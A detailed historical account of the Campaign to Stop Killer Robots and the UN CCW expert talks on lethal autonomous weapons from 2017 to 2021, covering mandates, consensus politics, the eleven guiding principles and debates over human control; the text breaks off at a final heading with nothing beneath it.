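# Stop Killer Robots and the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2021

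## How the formal talks began, and their first year

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments use the term but have not agreed on a definition. From 2017 to 2021 they discussed these weapons in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, attended the talks, lobbied delegations and pressed for a treaty. In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference closed without agreeing to negotiate one. The campaign blamed the convention's consensus rule, which, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), allows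 one country to stop a proposal.

### A coalition for a ban

Non-governmental organisations formed the campaign in October 2012 and launched it in April 2013. Human Rights Watch was a founder, and Mary Wareham of its arms division coordinated the coalition. The campaign wanted a treaty that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

Wareham gave the reasons to the GGE in November 2017, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. She said that letting a machine take a human life crosses a moral "red line", whether on the battlefield or in policing. Machines, she argued, may never have the human qualities that a fighter needs to obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. She also said that existing law offers no good way to hold anyone accountable when such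 a weapon kills unlawfully. The campaign did not oppose autonomous systems in general, civilian or military, but only weapons that attack without "meaningful human control".

It was debatable whether a ban could still be pre-emptive. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016) points out that roughly 30 countries had made or used weapons since 1980 that could choose and engage targets on their own. It argues that by speaking of "fully" autonomous weapons, supporters of a ban could avoid explaining how the future weapon would differ from these. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered in *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017) that a human operator supervises most existing systems in real time, and that militaries limit them to narrow tasks, targets and circumstances.

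Autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights question. A special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions reported on them in April 2013, and the Human Rights Council debated them that May. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that she urged states to treat the subject as a disarmament matter instead. In November 2013 the states that had joined the CCW agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. These lasted about a week in each of the next three years, and outside specialists spoke for much of the time.

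The CCW appealed to the campaign chiefly because it had already produced a pre-emptive ban. The treaty is a framework to which states add protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and in 1995 they added Protocol IV on blinding lasers before anyone had used them. The ban seems to have held, since in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) the parties welcomed the absence of any confirmed use. By August 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) was asking for a ban on autonomous weapons in a new Protocol VI. The parallel is imperfect because Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of one narrow type of device, while the campaign wanted to prohibit the development and production of a whole category whose boundary nobody had settled.

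### How the convention decides

The GGE makes recommendations to the CCW's High Contracting Parties, which decide at their annual meeting or at the larger Review Conference held about every five years. Both steps need consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects.

The consensus requirement is surprisingly hard to find in the written rules. The only relevant provision in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) is Rule 34, under which the conference takes its decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention, and Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus". Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research examined the question in Disarmament Insight (2011), when the parties were about to use the same rules again. Under Article 8, states adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and they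 had adopted the convention by consensus, so the requirement is clear for protocols. Caughley found it much less clear for lesser decisions. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 and went along with adopting the convention that way without conceding the principle, and he thought later delegates were mistaken to read Article 8 as imposing consensus on everything.

In practice, the parties nevertheless decided by consensus. A United Nations record of the preparations for the Second Review Conference includes a statement on Rule 34, for the president to read out, affirming that they had always done so and had never taken a decision by vote. The GGE had even less freedom to vote. When the parties renewed its mandate in November 2017, they required it to work and adopt its report "by consensus", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

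The parties decide by consensus and don't vote, so an objection leaves the previous arrangement in place. At the same November meeting the chair, Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, presented a revised agenda, but there was no consensus on it and the parties adopted the older version from August. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, attribute this to Turkey's objection to an item on explosive weapons in populated areas. The subject ended up under "other matters". A state that dislikes a proposal can also stay silent and let it through, as Russia had done a year earlier when the parties created the GGE.

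### A mandate to discuss

The plan for the GGE came out of the last informal meeting, in April 2016. It had little support among the major powers. That September, the United States thought a formal group premature and Russia urged caution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*. Russia still openly opposed the group at the Fifth Review Conference in December, and states agreed to it only on the last afternoon.

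The Review Conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and adopted the terms recommended in April. The group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning the technology, and to report to the High Contracting Parties. It could not draft any part of a protocol. At most, it could recommend that the parties authorise it or another body to negotiate, and any one state could keep that recommendation out of the report. If the recommendation was included, the parties would need consensus again to act on it. France, which favoured the process, described it to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee as a "discussion mandate".

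The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more hopeful. Its *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) called two weeks the "bare minimum" for credible progress, but noted that earlier groups of this kind had led to new protocols. Just Security pointed out that the group behind Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, had authority to negotiate, while this one had none. Ray Acheson's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016) had already called the proposed terms "unambitious". Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which helped found the campaign and publishes daily reports that are among the fullest public accounts of these meetings.

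### The unpaid bills

States that take part in CCW meetings pay for them through assessed contributions, and by 2017 several were years behind. A new UN accounting system made this worse by requiring the money for a meeting to arrive 90 days beforehand. The Review Conference had foreseen funding problems, so it scheduled the GGE's first session for April if the funds arrived by 1 March and for August if they did not. The second session was to follow in November.

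No meeting took place in April. On 26 April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) wrote to Brazil's foreign minister, asking Brazil to support a ban and pay its dues. Brazil had last paid in 2010 and owed the CCW $238,906, or 42 percent of all arrears. Just Security had estimated that the GGE's two weeks of meetings would cost roughly $277,000, so Brazil's debt would have covered most of that.

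On 30 May Rowland cancelled the August session. The campaign protested in *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017), which gave a larger figure for Brazil, 86 percent, as its share of the arrears on four disarmament treaties together. Wareham said that if the CCW could not act, countries must find other ways towards a ban. *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2017) reports that in a letter of 6 June Rowland also made the November session conditional on sufficient funds. On 21 August, the day the cancelled session should have opened, more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter urging the CCW to act.

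Brazil paid around September, which cut the deficit to $56,000 and saved the November session. The campaign continued to describe the obstacle as "ostensibly" financial, suggesting there might be another reason. Davis and Verbruggen don't support that suspicion and attribute the problem to the debts and the accounting system. Brazil also seems unlikely to have delayed payment to obstruct the talks, since it declared its support for a ban on the first morning of the November session.

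### Five days in November

The GGE met from 13 to 17 November 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill, India's disarmament ambassador. In the fullest record, *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2017) counted 86 participating countries. Teicher (2025), an adviser to another organisation, gave the same number in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*. Teicher thought the campaign was the most visible and outspoken group there, at least in public. The campaign had about three dozen people in the room. They could speak and hand out documents, but only states could submit working papers, agree to the report or block it.

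Gill built the week around panels of invited experts on technology, military effects, and law and ethics, followed by a final panel on questions common to all three. He avoided defining the weapons because earlier talks had stalled on that question. In his three-page discussion paper, he asked broad questions about the implications of the new technologies. The campaign thought this agenda was too broad because it included artificial intelligence in general, and also too narrow because it no longer covered human rights. Human Rights Watch complained to the meeting that such a group was meant for governments to deliberate, but this one was holding question-and-answer sessions with academics.

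The panels did produce one useful exchange. Acheson (2017) reports in *Confronting reality* that when Russia argued that deployment was still far off, the technology panel disagreed. The panelists said that an autonomous weapon able to comply with IHL was far off, but that a crude one, set to attack a single category of person, was already possible. Two of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought that states could verify a ban with industry's help, much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons.

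Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the call for a ban that week, which brought the campaign's list to 22 states. Three of the 22, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, were not parties to the CCW, so the list included 19 of the convention's 125 members. Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, called for a legally binding instrument, though not specifically for a ban.

France and Germany thought a ban premature and proposed, as a compromise, a legally non-binding political declaration followed by a code of conduct. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland favoured this approach. Pakistan would accept a declaration only as a step towards binding rules, and Chile said a declaration could not replace a prohibition. Human Rights Watch went further and argued that relying on voluntary measures meant taking the pursuit of these weapons for granted and would slow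 progress towards a ban.

The governments that opposed a ban argued mostly from timing. The United States and the United Kingdom said it was "too early" to support one. Israel pointed to the "futuristic nature" of the weapons and the range of opinion about them, and recommended going slowly. Russia argued that deployment was distant, and had earlier noted that no standard definition existed. The United States also said it did not support a legal agreement, or even a political one, at that time. The year before, it had spoken of possible benefits from autonomy, in greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, an argument that would still apply as the technology matured. China had seen a need for new international law in December 2016, yet Wareham lists it among the states that opposed any action at this stage.

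Nearly every state that spoke accepted that people must keep some form of control over weapons. Russia wrote in its working paper that an "overwhelming majority" considered the loss of meaningful human control inadmissible. But states did not agree on what such control consisted of, and the general principle, which Russia and the campaign could both endorse, did not yet commit them to much.

Most delegations thought the draft report lacked ambition and urgency. Gill told them that from a national point of view he shared their disappointment, but that it could help focus the next year's work. He told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warned against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue (Agence France-Presse, *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks*, 2017). He was happy with the start and thought it unwise to rush. Wareham replied that countries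 had no time to waste on talk while militaries and defence companies were spending heavily on the technology. Gill's caution was reasonable for a chair who needed every delegation to agree to the report, but it did not answer her point about the pace of development outside the talks.

### What the campaign asked for

The campaign had gone to Geneva with three stated objectives, and Wareham's report grades each of them.

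| Objective | Result | Wareham's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks of GGE meetings in 2018, some of them in the first half of the year | Ten days, in April and August | Mixed success |
| Keep the full list of topics from 2016, and have states commit to identifying options for action | The 2016 mandate continued, and possible options became one of three areas of work | Achieved |
| Have all states acknowledge the need for international regulation and explain their position on a ban | Three more states for a ban; Israel, Russia, the UK and the US strongly against even political measures | Realised to a certain extent |

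These marks are generous. Few states had argued for more than two weeks of talks, mainly because of the cost. The one clear success was that the old mandate survived, and the campaign was then criticising governments for merely extending it.

Human Rights Watch proposed a timetable to the GGE in which the four or more weeks of meetings in 2018 would prepare for negotiations, the parties would adopt a negotiating mandate at the end of that year, and they would conclude Protocol VI by the end of 2019. It asked for at least four weeks because the CCW had succeeded only on issues to which it gave that much time. It set the deadline because it feared the weapons would be developed before the protocol was concluded. However, every stage of the plan needed the consent of governments that had just said it was too early, and an extra fortnight of meetings would not by itself have changed their minds.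 The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots allowed for this in *2017* (2017), telling states to look for other routes if the CCW failed to deliver quickly.

That review also called 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy. The phrase is a fair description of the schedule, since governments had promised to double the time for talks but met for five days, no more than in each of the informal years, and spent much of that time on lectures. It describes national positions less well, because the Non-Aligned Movement's call for binding law was new. After the campaign's complaints, the CCW's incoming officeholders announced in December that they would bring the first session of 2018 forward to February. On 11 January, after checking on rooms and funding, Gill moved it back to 9 April.

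## 2018 and 2019: the guiding principles and the first bid for a negotiating mandate

In 2018 Gill turned to what people have to do to keep control of a weapon, a question the first year had left unanswered. At the April session he showed delegations a chart, the "sunrise slide", with four points in a weapon's life at which people can control it: research and development, testing and certification, deployment, and use, when an operator may still be able to call off the attack. Some delegations wanted to add political decisions before development and assessment after use. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists all six.

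The chart gave the group something to discuss while it still had no definition of the weapons. It also broadened the idea of control. The campaign cared most about control over the selection and attack of targets, but a government could now argue that its engineers, testers and commanders had exercised control before launch. Delegations maintained that spreading control over several points did not weaken responsibility. But Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen write in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states could not agree on how much control was needed, or what kind.

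Gill sorted the proposals for action into four options. One was a legally binding instrument, which the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states favoured. France and Germany still proposed a political declaration. Other states wanted practical measures under existing law, chiefly better weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States preferred the remaining option, to do nothing more, on the ground that IHL already covered these weapons. Britain also thought existing law sufficient, according to the country's United Nations Association (UNA-UK).

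The campaign's list of states that wanted a ban grew in April. Austria was the first European Union member to join it, and China the first permanent member of the UN Security Council. China's support was more limited than it appeared. China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, and its definition covered only those that nobody could stop after activation, that were indiscriminate and that evolved by themselves. Armies seem to have little reason to want such weapons.

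### Austria, Brazil and Chile ask for negotiations

In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the High Contracting Parties set up a group to negotiate a "legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control" over the weapons' critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. The three states adopted the campaign's standard of meaningful human control but did not write its ban into the mandate. Such a treaty might prohibit a class of weapon or only set conditions for using one, so a state unsure about a ban could still support the proposal. Germany made a milder proposal to keep the discussion mandate and have the group focus on options for an "Outcome Document", without specifying the document's legal status.

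The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* counted a majority of the 88 participating states in favour of starting negotiations in 2019. That majority seems to depend on treating members of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group as supporters of their groups' positions. The campaign was stricter when it compiled its list of states supporting a ban, which then had 26 names, and it asked members of both groups for national statements. A treaty clearly had wide support, but it is uncertain how many governments would have pressed for one on their own.

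The five states that wanted no further measures opposed both the proposal and a political declaration. Russia and the United States did not want to negotiate before the group had a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem. Several other governments were still undecided. The group therefore recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 under the existing mandate.

The group did agree on some substance. Gill had drafted a list of points on which delegations seemed to converge, and they spent two days negotiating the list, finishing at 1:15 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. They argued about whether human rights were relevant, whether to discuss the weapons' supposed benefits and how prescriptive the language should be. The final text was much shorter than the draft and contained ten "possible guiding principles", which states affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future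 discussions".

### Who cut the days

At the annual meeting in November, the campaign tried to build on this result. In *Statement on the Way Forward*, Wareham called the principle of human responsibility the year's most significant result. She argued that states had shown they could negotiate on substance and should start on a treaty. She asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2019 and a Protocol VI by 2020, a year later than the deadline Human Rights Watch had proposed in 2017.

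The parties instead kept the discussion mandate and cut the formal talks from ten days to seven, five in March and two in August. Russia wanted the cut. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed "Russia alone" in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the campaign, also reported that Russia had insisted on seven days. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for a research institute rather than the campaign, agree. A shorter session was already under consideration, since UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a budget for the meeting that assumed only five days. Some delegations also complained about the cost of attending, while others wanted twenty days.

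In *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*, Klare attributes the failure to agree on a negotiating mandate mainly to Russia but also to a few other countries. The campaign named Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as unable to support treaty negotiations in any forum. Even if Russia had given way in November, the proposal would still have faced opposition from these four countries.

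### The night of 21 August

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019. He held informal meetings to make up for the three official days that Russia had cut, but these had no interpretation, and France complained that delegations could not take part on equal terms.

The last formal session ran until 3:08 on the morning of 22 August. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the Russian delegation repeatedly denied during the night that autonomy was a key characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons. Acheson (2019) calls this "rather surreal" in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*. Russia's reason was that many existing weapons had autonomy, which it said was not necessarily a problem, and it wanted the talks to cover only future weapons with advanced artificial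 intelligence. At the April 2018 session, a Russian robotics professor had cited the P-700 Granit, an anti-ship missile from the 1980s, as an example of effective intelligent decision-making. If autonomy defined the category, weapons like that might fall into it. But Russia had also refused to negotiate without a working definition, and autonomy was the most obvious element of one.

Russia also asked for changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions, and officials put the document on a screen to track them. Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on bias in algorithms had disappeared when nobody had objected to it, but they got no real answer. Acheson concludes that the talks favoured military powers in ways beyond their ability to block a text.

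The longest dispute of the night was over the words "human control". The United States insisted on removing them as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report, and Acheson records that France, Russia and Britain also objected to them. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to put them back. France's objection was odd because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not let a machine "escape any form of human control".

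The United States argued that people read "control" in different and even contradictory ways. It preferred "human judgement", the term in a Pentagon directive under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of it. The choice of word matters because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no means of stopping the weapon. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Gjorgjinski records that several delegations thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. They were right about bullets and shells, but these do not choose a target after that point, as an autonomous weapon can.

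The final report used "human-machine interaction" as its general term. The word "control" remained in one of the principles, as part of the military phrase "command and control". The Americans said they were open to discussing human control in future, and supporters of human control said they would expect that discussion in 2020.

### The eleven principles

The group dropped the word "possible" from the ten principles of 2018 and added an eleventh, which it placed third. Richard Moyes went through the principles paragraph by paragraph in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). Article 36, a British organisation and member of the campaign, shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews.

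| Principle | Content in paraphrase | Article 36's comment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | Adds nothing, since no state had denied it |
| (b) | Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because machines cannot be accountable | Useful, though arguably obvious |
| (c), **new in 2019** | Human-machine interaction, in various forms and at various stages, should ensure lawful use; its quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon | A useful "placeholder" that gives little guidance |
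| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | Answers the claim that nobody would be accountable, but misses a harder problem |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Restates a treaty duty |
| (f) | States should consider physical and cyber security, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons | Could apply to any weapon; the mention of terrorists is a backward step |
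| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment | Could also apply to any weapon, but may open productive ground |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold IHL | Mainly a political reply to critics of the weapons |
| (i) | Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human | Probably a useful reminder |
| (j) | Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology | An anxiety "wildly out of step with reality" |
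| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework, which seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations | Ends the text on a "flat note of insecurity" |

A state that affirmed the principles on law and accountability, (a), (b), (d) and (e), cannot consistently argue that these weapons fall outside the law, or blame the machine for an unlawful killing. But the principles don't settle how much a person must know or do to be responsible. Moyes raises the harder problem of a commander who is formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that the commander is not reasonably responsible for the results. The chain of command would be intact, so (d) would be satisfied. Moyes also objects that the principles never mention human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict. The campaign had raised one such use, policing, in 2017.

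Principle (c) comes closest to the campaign's demand, because it connects what people do with whether the weapon's use is lawful. But it sets no minimum for human involvement, and its term "operational context" is vague. The term might mean the circumstances of a particular attack or, as Moyes points out, just that the weapon operates at sea.

States accept in principles (f) and (g) that they should consider hacking, proliferation and failure, but they do not agree on which risks would be too great. Moyes finds (g) the most promising because a risk assessment could cover unpredictable behaviour and harm that builds up over many attacks. IHL does not capture that cumulative harm because it judges attacks one at a time.

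The United States was the main backer of principle (h), which reflects its argument that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Moyes accepts that some technology may reduce risk compared with older weapons. But he objects that people can already comply with the law by declining to attack, and that the states making this argument don't admit to any failure of compliance that the technology would correct. On (j), he notes that the ban on blinding lasers had no effect on civilian technology, though he takes more seriously the worry that a treaty might restrict access to dual-use products. Principle (k) leaves states free to negotiate elsewhere, because it calls the CCW only "an" appropriate framework.

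### What the principles would forbid

In 2018, delegations discussed an anti-tank artillery round that releases two smaller munitions over an area chosen by a human. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call it off after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in their weapons reviews. Delegations disagreed about whether it belonged in the talks, since some wanted to exclude existing weapons.

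None of the eleven principles forbids the weapon. IHL applies to it, as (a) requires, and the two reviews that (e) calls for found it lawful. A person chose the area and gave the order to fire, which satisfies (b) and (d) as written. Principle (c) allows various forms of interaction, and choosing the area is one of them. An army could carry out the checks in (f) and (g) and still keep the weapon. Principle (h) supports using it, because the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. The other three principles concern how states discuss and regulate the technology.

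If the munition looked for people instead of tanks, firing it over a town would very probably break IHL's rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. A competent review should find that use unlawful, but the prohibition would come from existing law, which each state would apply to itself. If a state decided that its sensors could reliably tell civilians from combatants, none of the guiding principles would stop it from letting the weapon choose whom to kill.

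The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, asked states in November whether weapons designed to use force against people were acceptable at all. In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), the ICRC welcomed the group's report and the new principle in particular. It said that existing law already constrains autonomy, because combatants must be able to make judgements about each attack in its context, but does not provide all the answers. It wanted states to limit the types of weapon and the situations of use, and left open whether they should do so through policies, standards or a treaty. The ICRC welcomed the principles as a starting point, so Moyes's criticism applies less to its position than to that of anyone who treated them as a result.

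France and Germany came close to doing that. On 26 September 2019, before the CCW parties had endorsed the principles, foreign ministers from dozens of countries backed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. The declaration came from the Alliance for Multilateralism, a French and German initiative, and had the eleven principles attached. Wareham notes that it was the first time so many senior figures had acknowledged the issue together. Moyes thought the new label would let France and Germany argue that they had delivered the political declaration they had promised. Their 2017 proposal went further, however. States would have affirmed that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and maintain control over autonomous weapons, and the eleven principles contain neither commitment in those terms.

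### The campaign's change of tone

In 2018 the campaign approved of the principles but objected to the procedure. Wareham thanked Gill, but within days she was "dismayed" by the November outcome and suggested looking for another route to a treaty. The campaign's *Report on Activities 2018* blamed states that abused consensus for "lowest-common denominator" decisions.

By the end of 2019 its members were criticising the substance as well. Acheson's main complaint in August was that human control had vanished from the report. In *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, written for Article 36, Brehm said the principles neither stated core values nor committed anyone to particular behaviour. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin were more positive, and thought the group had made significant progress because states now agreed that autonomy in weapons could not be unlimited. Both views are defensible, because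 states did agree on that general idea but the principles added no limits to those already in law.

The campaign also repeated its warning that states might negotiate elsewhere, for instance in the UN General Assembly. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin pointed out that such a process would need a state to lead and pay for it, and none had clearly come forward. The campaign had prepared for negotiations in either place, and at the November meeting it presented a paper on the key elements of a treaty.

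### A mandate for two more years

The High Contracting Parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019 and endorsed the eleven principles. They also had to settle two disputes left over from August. Almost all states wanted the group to meet for thirty days over the next two years. Only Russia opposed this, arguing that the CCW's finances were poor and that twenty days were enough. The parties agreed on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021.

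The other dispute was over whether to add the word "development" to the group's mandate. The August session had agreed that the group would clarify and consider, but not develop, "aspects of the normative and operational framework" on these weapons. Russia argued that the group had no right to change its own mandate and that the question should wait for the 2021 Review Conference, but it gave way. In the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the parties asked for consensus recommendations on the framework's "clarification, consideration and development". Delegates had negotiated the final report behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpreters, a procedure that Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, calls unprecedented.

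Nobody had agreed on what the framework was. Gjorgjinski suggested that the normative part might set limits on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, possibly with prohibitions, and that the operational part might collect good practice for weapons within those limits. States that wanted a treaty could read "development" as permission to work towards one, while those that thought existing law sufficient could take the framework to be that law and offer to clarify it. Brehm observed that the mandate left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions", and the campaign called it convoluted and ambiguous. The ambiguity probably made agreement possible. The group was to resume in June 2020 under Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia and bring its recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in 2021.

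## 2020 and 2021: the push for a treaty mandate and its defeat

Kārkliņš never chaired a session. The pandemic prevented the meetings planned for June and August 2020, and governments disagreed about what to do instead. France, the United States and most other states wanted to continue online or in a hybrid format, with some delegates in the room and others remote. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that delegations had unequal technology and worked in different time zones. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person. Laura Bruun, who followed the talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the group settled on five days of hybrid meetings in September and five in November.

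In the meantime, Kārkliņš asked governments to explain in writing how they would apply the guiding principles nationally and what they would recommend for the "normative and operational framework" that the 2019 mandate had left undefined. Twenty-six states, the Non-Aligned Movement and several civil society organisations contributed. Finland and France thought the principles were ready for use, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) that states had meant the principles to guide their deliberations, not to be the outcome, and used the rest of the paper to propose a treaty.

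The group met from 21 to 25 September, with Gjorgjinski again as chair. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 56 of the 125 parties at the session. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the phrase "human control", which had caused the longest dispute of the previous year. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the session had "no official status". The argument over that claim contributed to a last-minute postponement of the parties' annual meeting in November. The GGE's November session did not take place either, because of health restrictions in Geneva. The parties did not agree on dates and officeholders for 2021 until April. That month Gjorgjinski issued a summary in place of the report that the group had failed to agree on.

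Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited these formalities to halt the process. The practical objections are weak evidence of this, because Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela, which all wanted new law, raised them too. Russia denied the session's status after it had taken place, which is stronger evidence.

### A ban becomes a ban with rules

In March 2019 the campaign was still asking mainly for a prohibition. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), Wareham told the GGE that the campaign preferred a treaty prohibiting weapons that can select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also establish such control as a principle.

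The change came that November, in the paper on treaty elements that the campaign took to the annual meeting. The treaty outlined in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor data, and it would have three parts:

- a general duty to keep the use of force under meaningful human control
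- prohibitions on weapons that by their nature escape such control, for instance because machine learning has made them too complex for their users to understand
- positive obligations for all the other weapons, such as making sure that operators understand the system, or limiting where and for how long it operates

The campaign's public language took longer to change. In a statement that same month, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) still urged states to "ban fully autonomous weapons". A year later, its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) told governments that "certain" autonomous weapons were unacceptable in themselves and that people must be able to control the rest. The 2019 paper had suggested that the treaty "could" prohibit weapons that target people, even under meaningful human control, but the 2020 brief said that states must prohibit them.

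The new demand covered more weapons than the old one but would not ban all of them. The anti-tank munition that delegations discussed in 2018 finds its target by sensor, so it would fall under the treaty. It would probably stay legal if the army using it limited the area and duration of each attack. A version that targeted people would be illegal, however well its sensors could tell soldiers from civilians. The guiding principles had left that case open. The campaign also relied less on the word "fully", which critics had found evasive in 2016.

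In May 2021 the ICRC came to a similar position and recommended legally binding rules, having left the form of new limits open in 2019. It wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the others strictly. This helped the campaign considerably, since governments could not easily dismiss the ICRC's reading of humanitarian law as activism. But France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether its proposed limits on targets were legally feasible.

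### Three sessions under Pecsteen

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, a Belgian ambassador, chaired the group in 2021. It met from 3 to 13 August, from 24 September to 1 October and from 2 to 8 December. That was twenty days in all, more than in any previous year, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

In August Pecsteen circulated a paper of possible recommendations. Following a French and German idea, he suggested that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that the law could sort weapons by their degree of autonomy. Some older disputes also continued. India, Israel and Russia wanted to confine the talks to "lethal" systems, though most delegations pointed out that using a non-lethal weapon can also violate IHL. Canada, Israel and the United States opposed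 "human control" as the agreed term.

Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, nevertheless thought the discussion had been "transformed". He wrote that states had earlier talked past one another but were now considering the same kind of response, a combination of prohibitions and regulations. SIPRI's account partly supports him. What Bruun calls a two-tier approach gained support during the year, and delegations seemed to converge on prohibiting weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL and regulating the others according to their use.

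That convergence was more limited than it appeared, because a state could accept the first tier without giving up anything. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group had already concluded in 2019 that states must not use a weapon that is incapable of complying with IHL. The campaign and the ICRC wanted the prohibitions to include weapons that target people, and the group was divided on this.

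### Whether existing law was enough

States at the September session argued largely about whether existing international humanitarian law (IHL) was sufficient. All agreed that it applied. At least twenty states and the Non-Aligned Movement said that new rules were needed to supplement it, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), which took their positions mostly from UN recordings of the session. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent states that considered IHL sufficient.

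The United States argued that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance with it. It made a similar ethical argument, citing greater accuracy and better protection in combat. It would accept new guidance if it was voluntary, and spent much of 2021 promoting a code of conduct. Russia also held that existing IHL could deal with the weapons. It opposed any new norms but would accept a non-binding manual or a compendium of existing law. India objected to the detail in Pecsteen's paper, calling its text on weapons reviews too prescriptive because it considered such reviews a national matter.

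Human Rights Watch replied that the disagreement was a reason for a treaty, since it showed that states did not know how the law would apply. The inference doesn't quite follow, because governments can agree on what a law requires and still differ on whether it requires enough. But in 2021 they also disagreed about what it required. Austria and Brazil held that IHL requires value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States did not think IHL explicitly required human involvement. An army that accepted the second reading could lawfully field a weapon that Austria would consider illegal, and the ICRC warned of this outcome.

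Portugal proposed the compendium as a way forward, and said that it would not rule out a treaty later. Several opponents of a treaty adopted the idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction". Its drafters would also have had to address the disagreement over human judgement, by either choosing one reading or recording both.

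Some states said that the GGE had no power to recommend negotiations. Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that the "development" of a framework in the 2019 mandate included negotiating one. The mandate's ambiguous wording allowed this broad reading.

### The draft report and the last day

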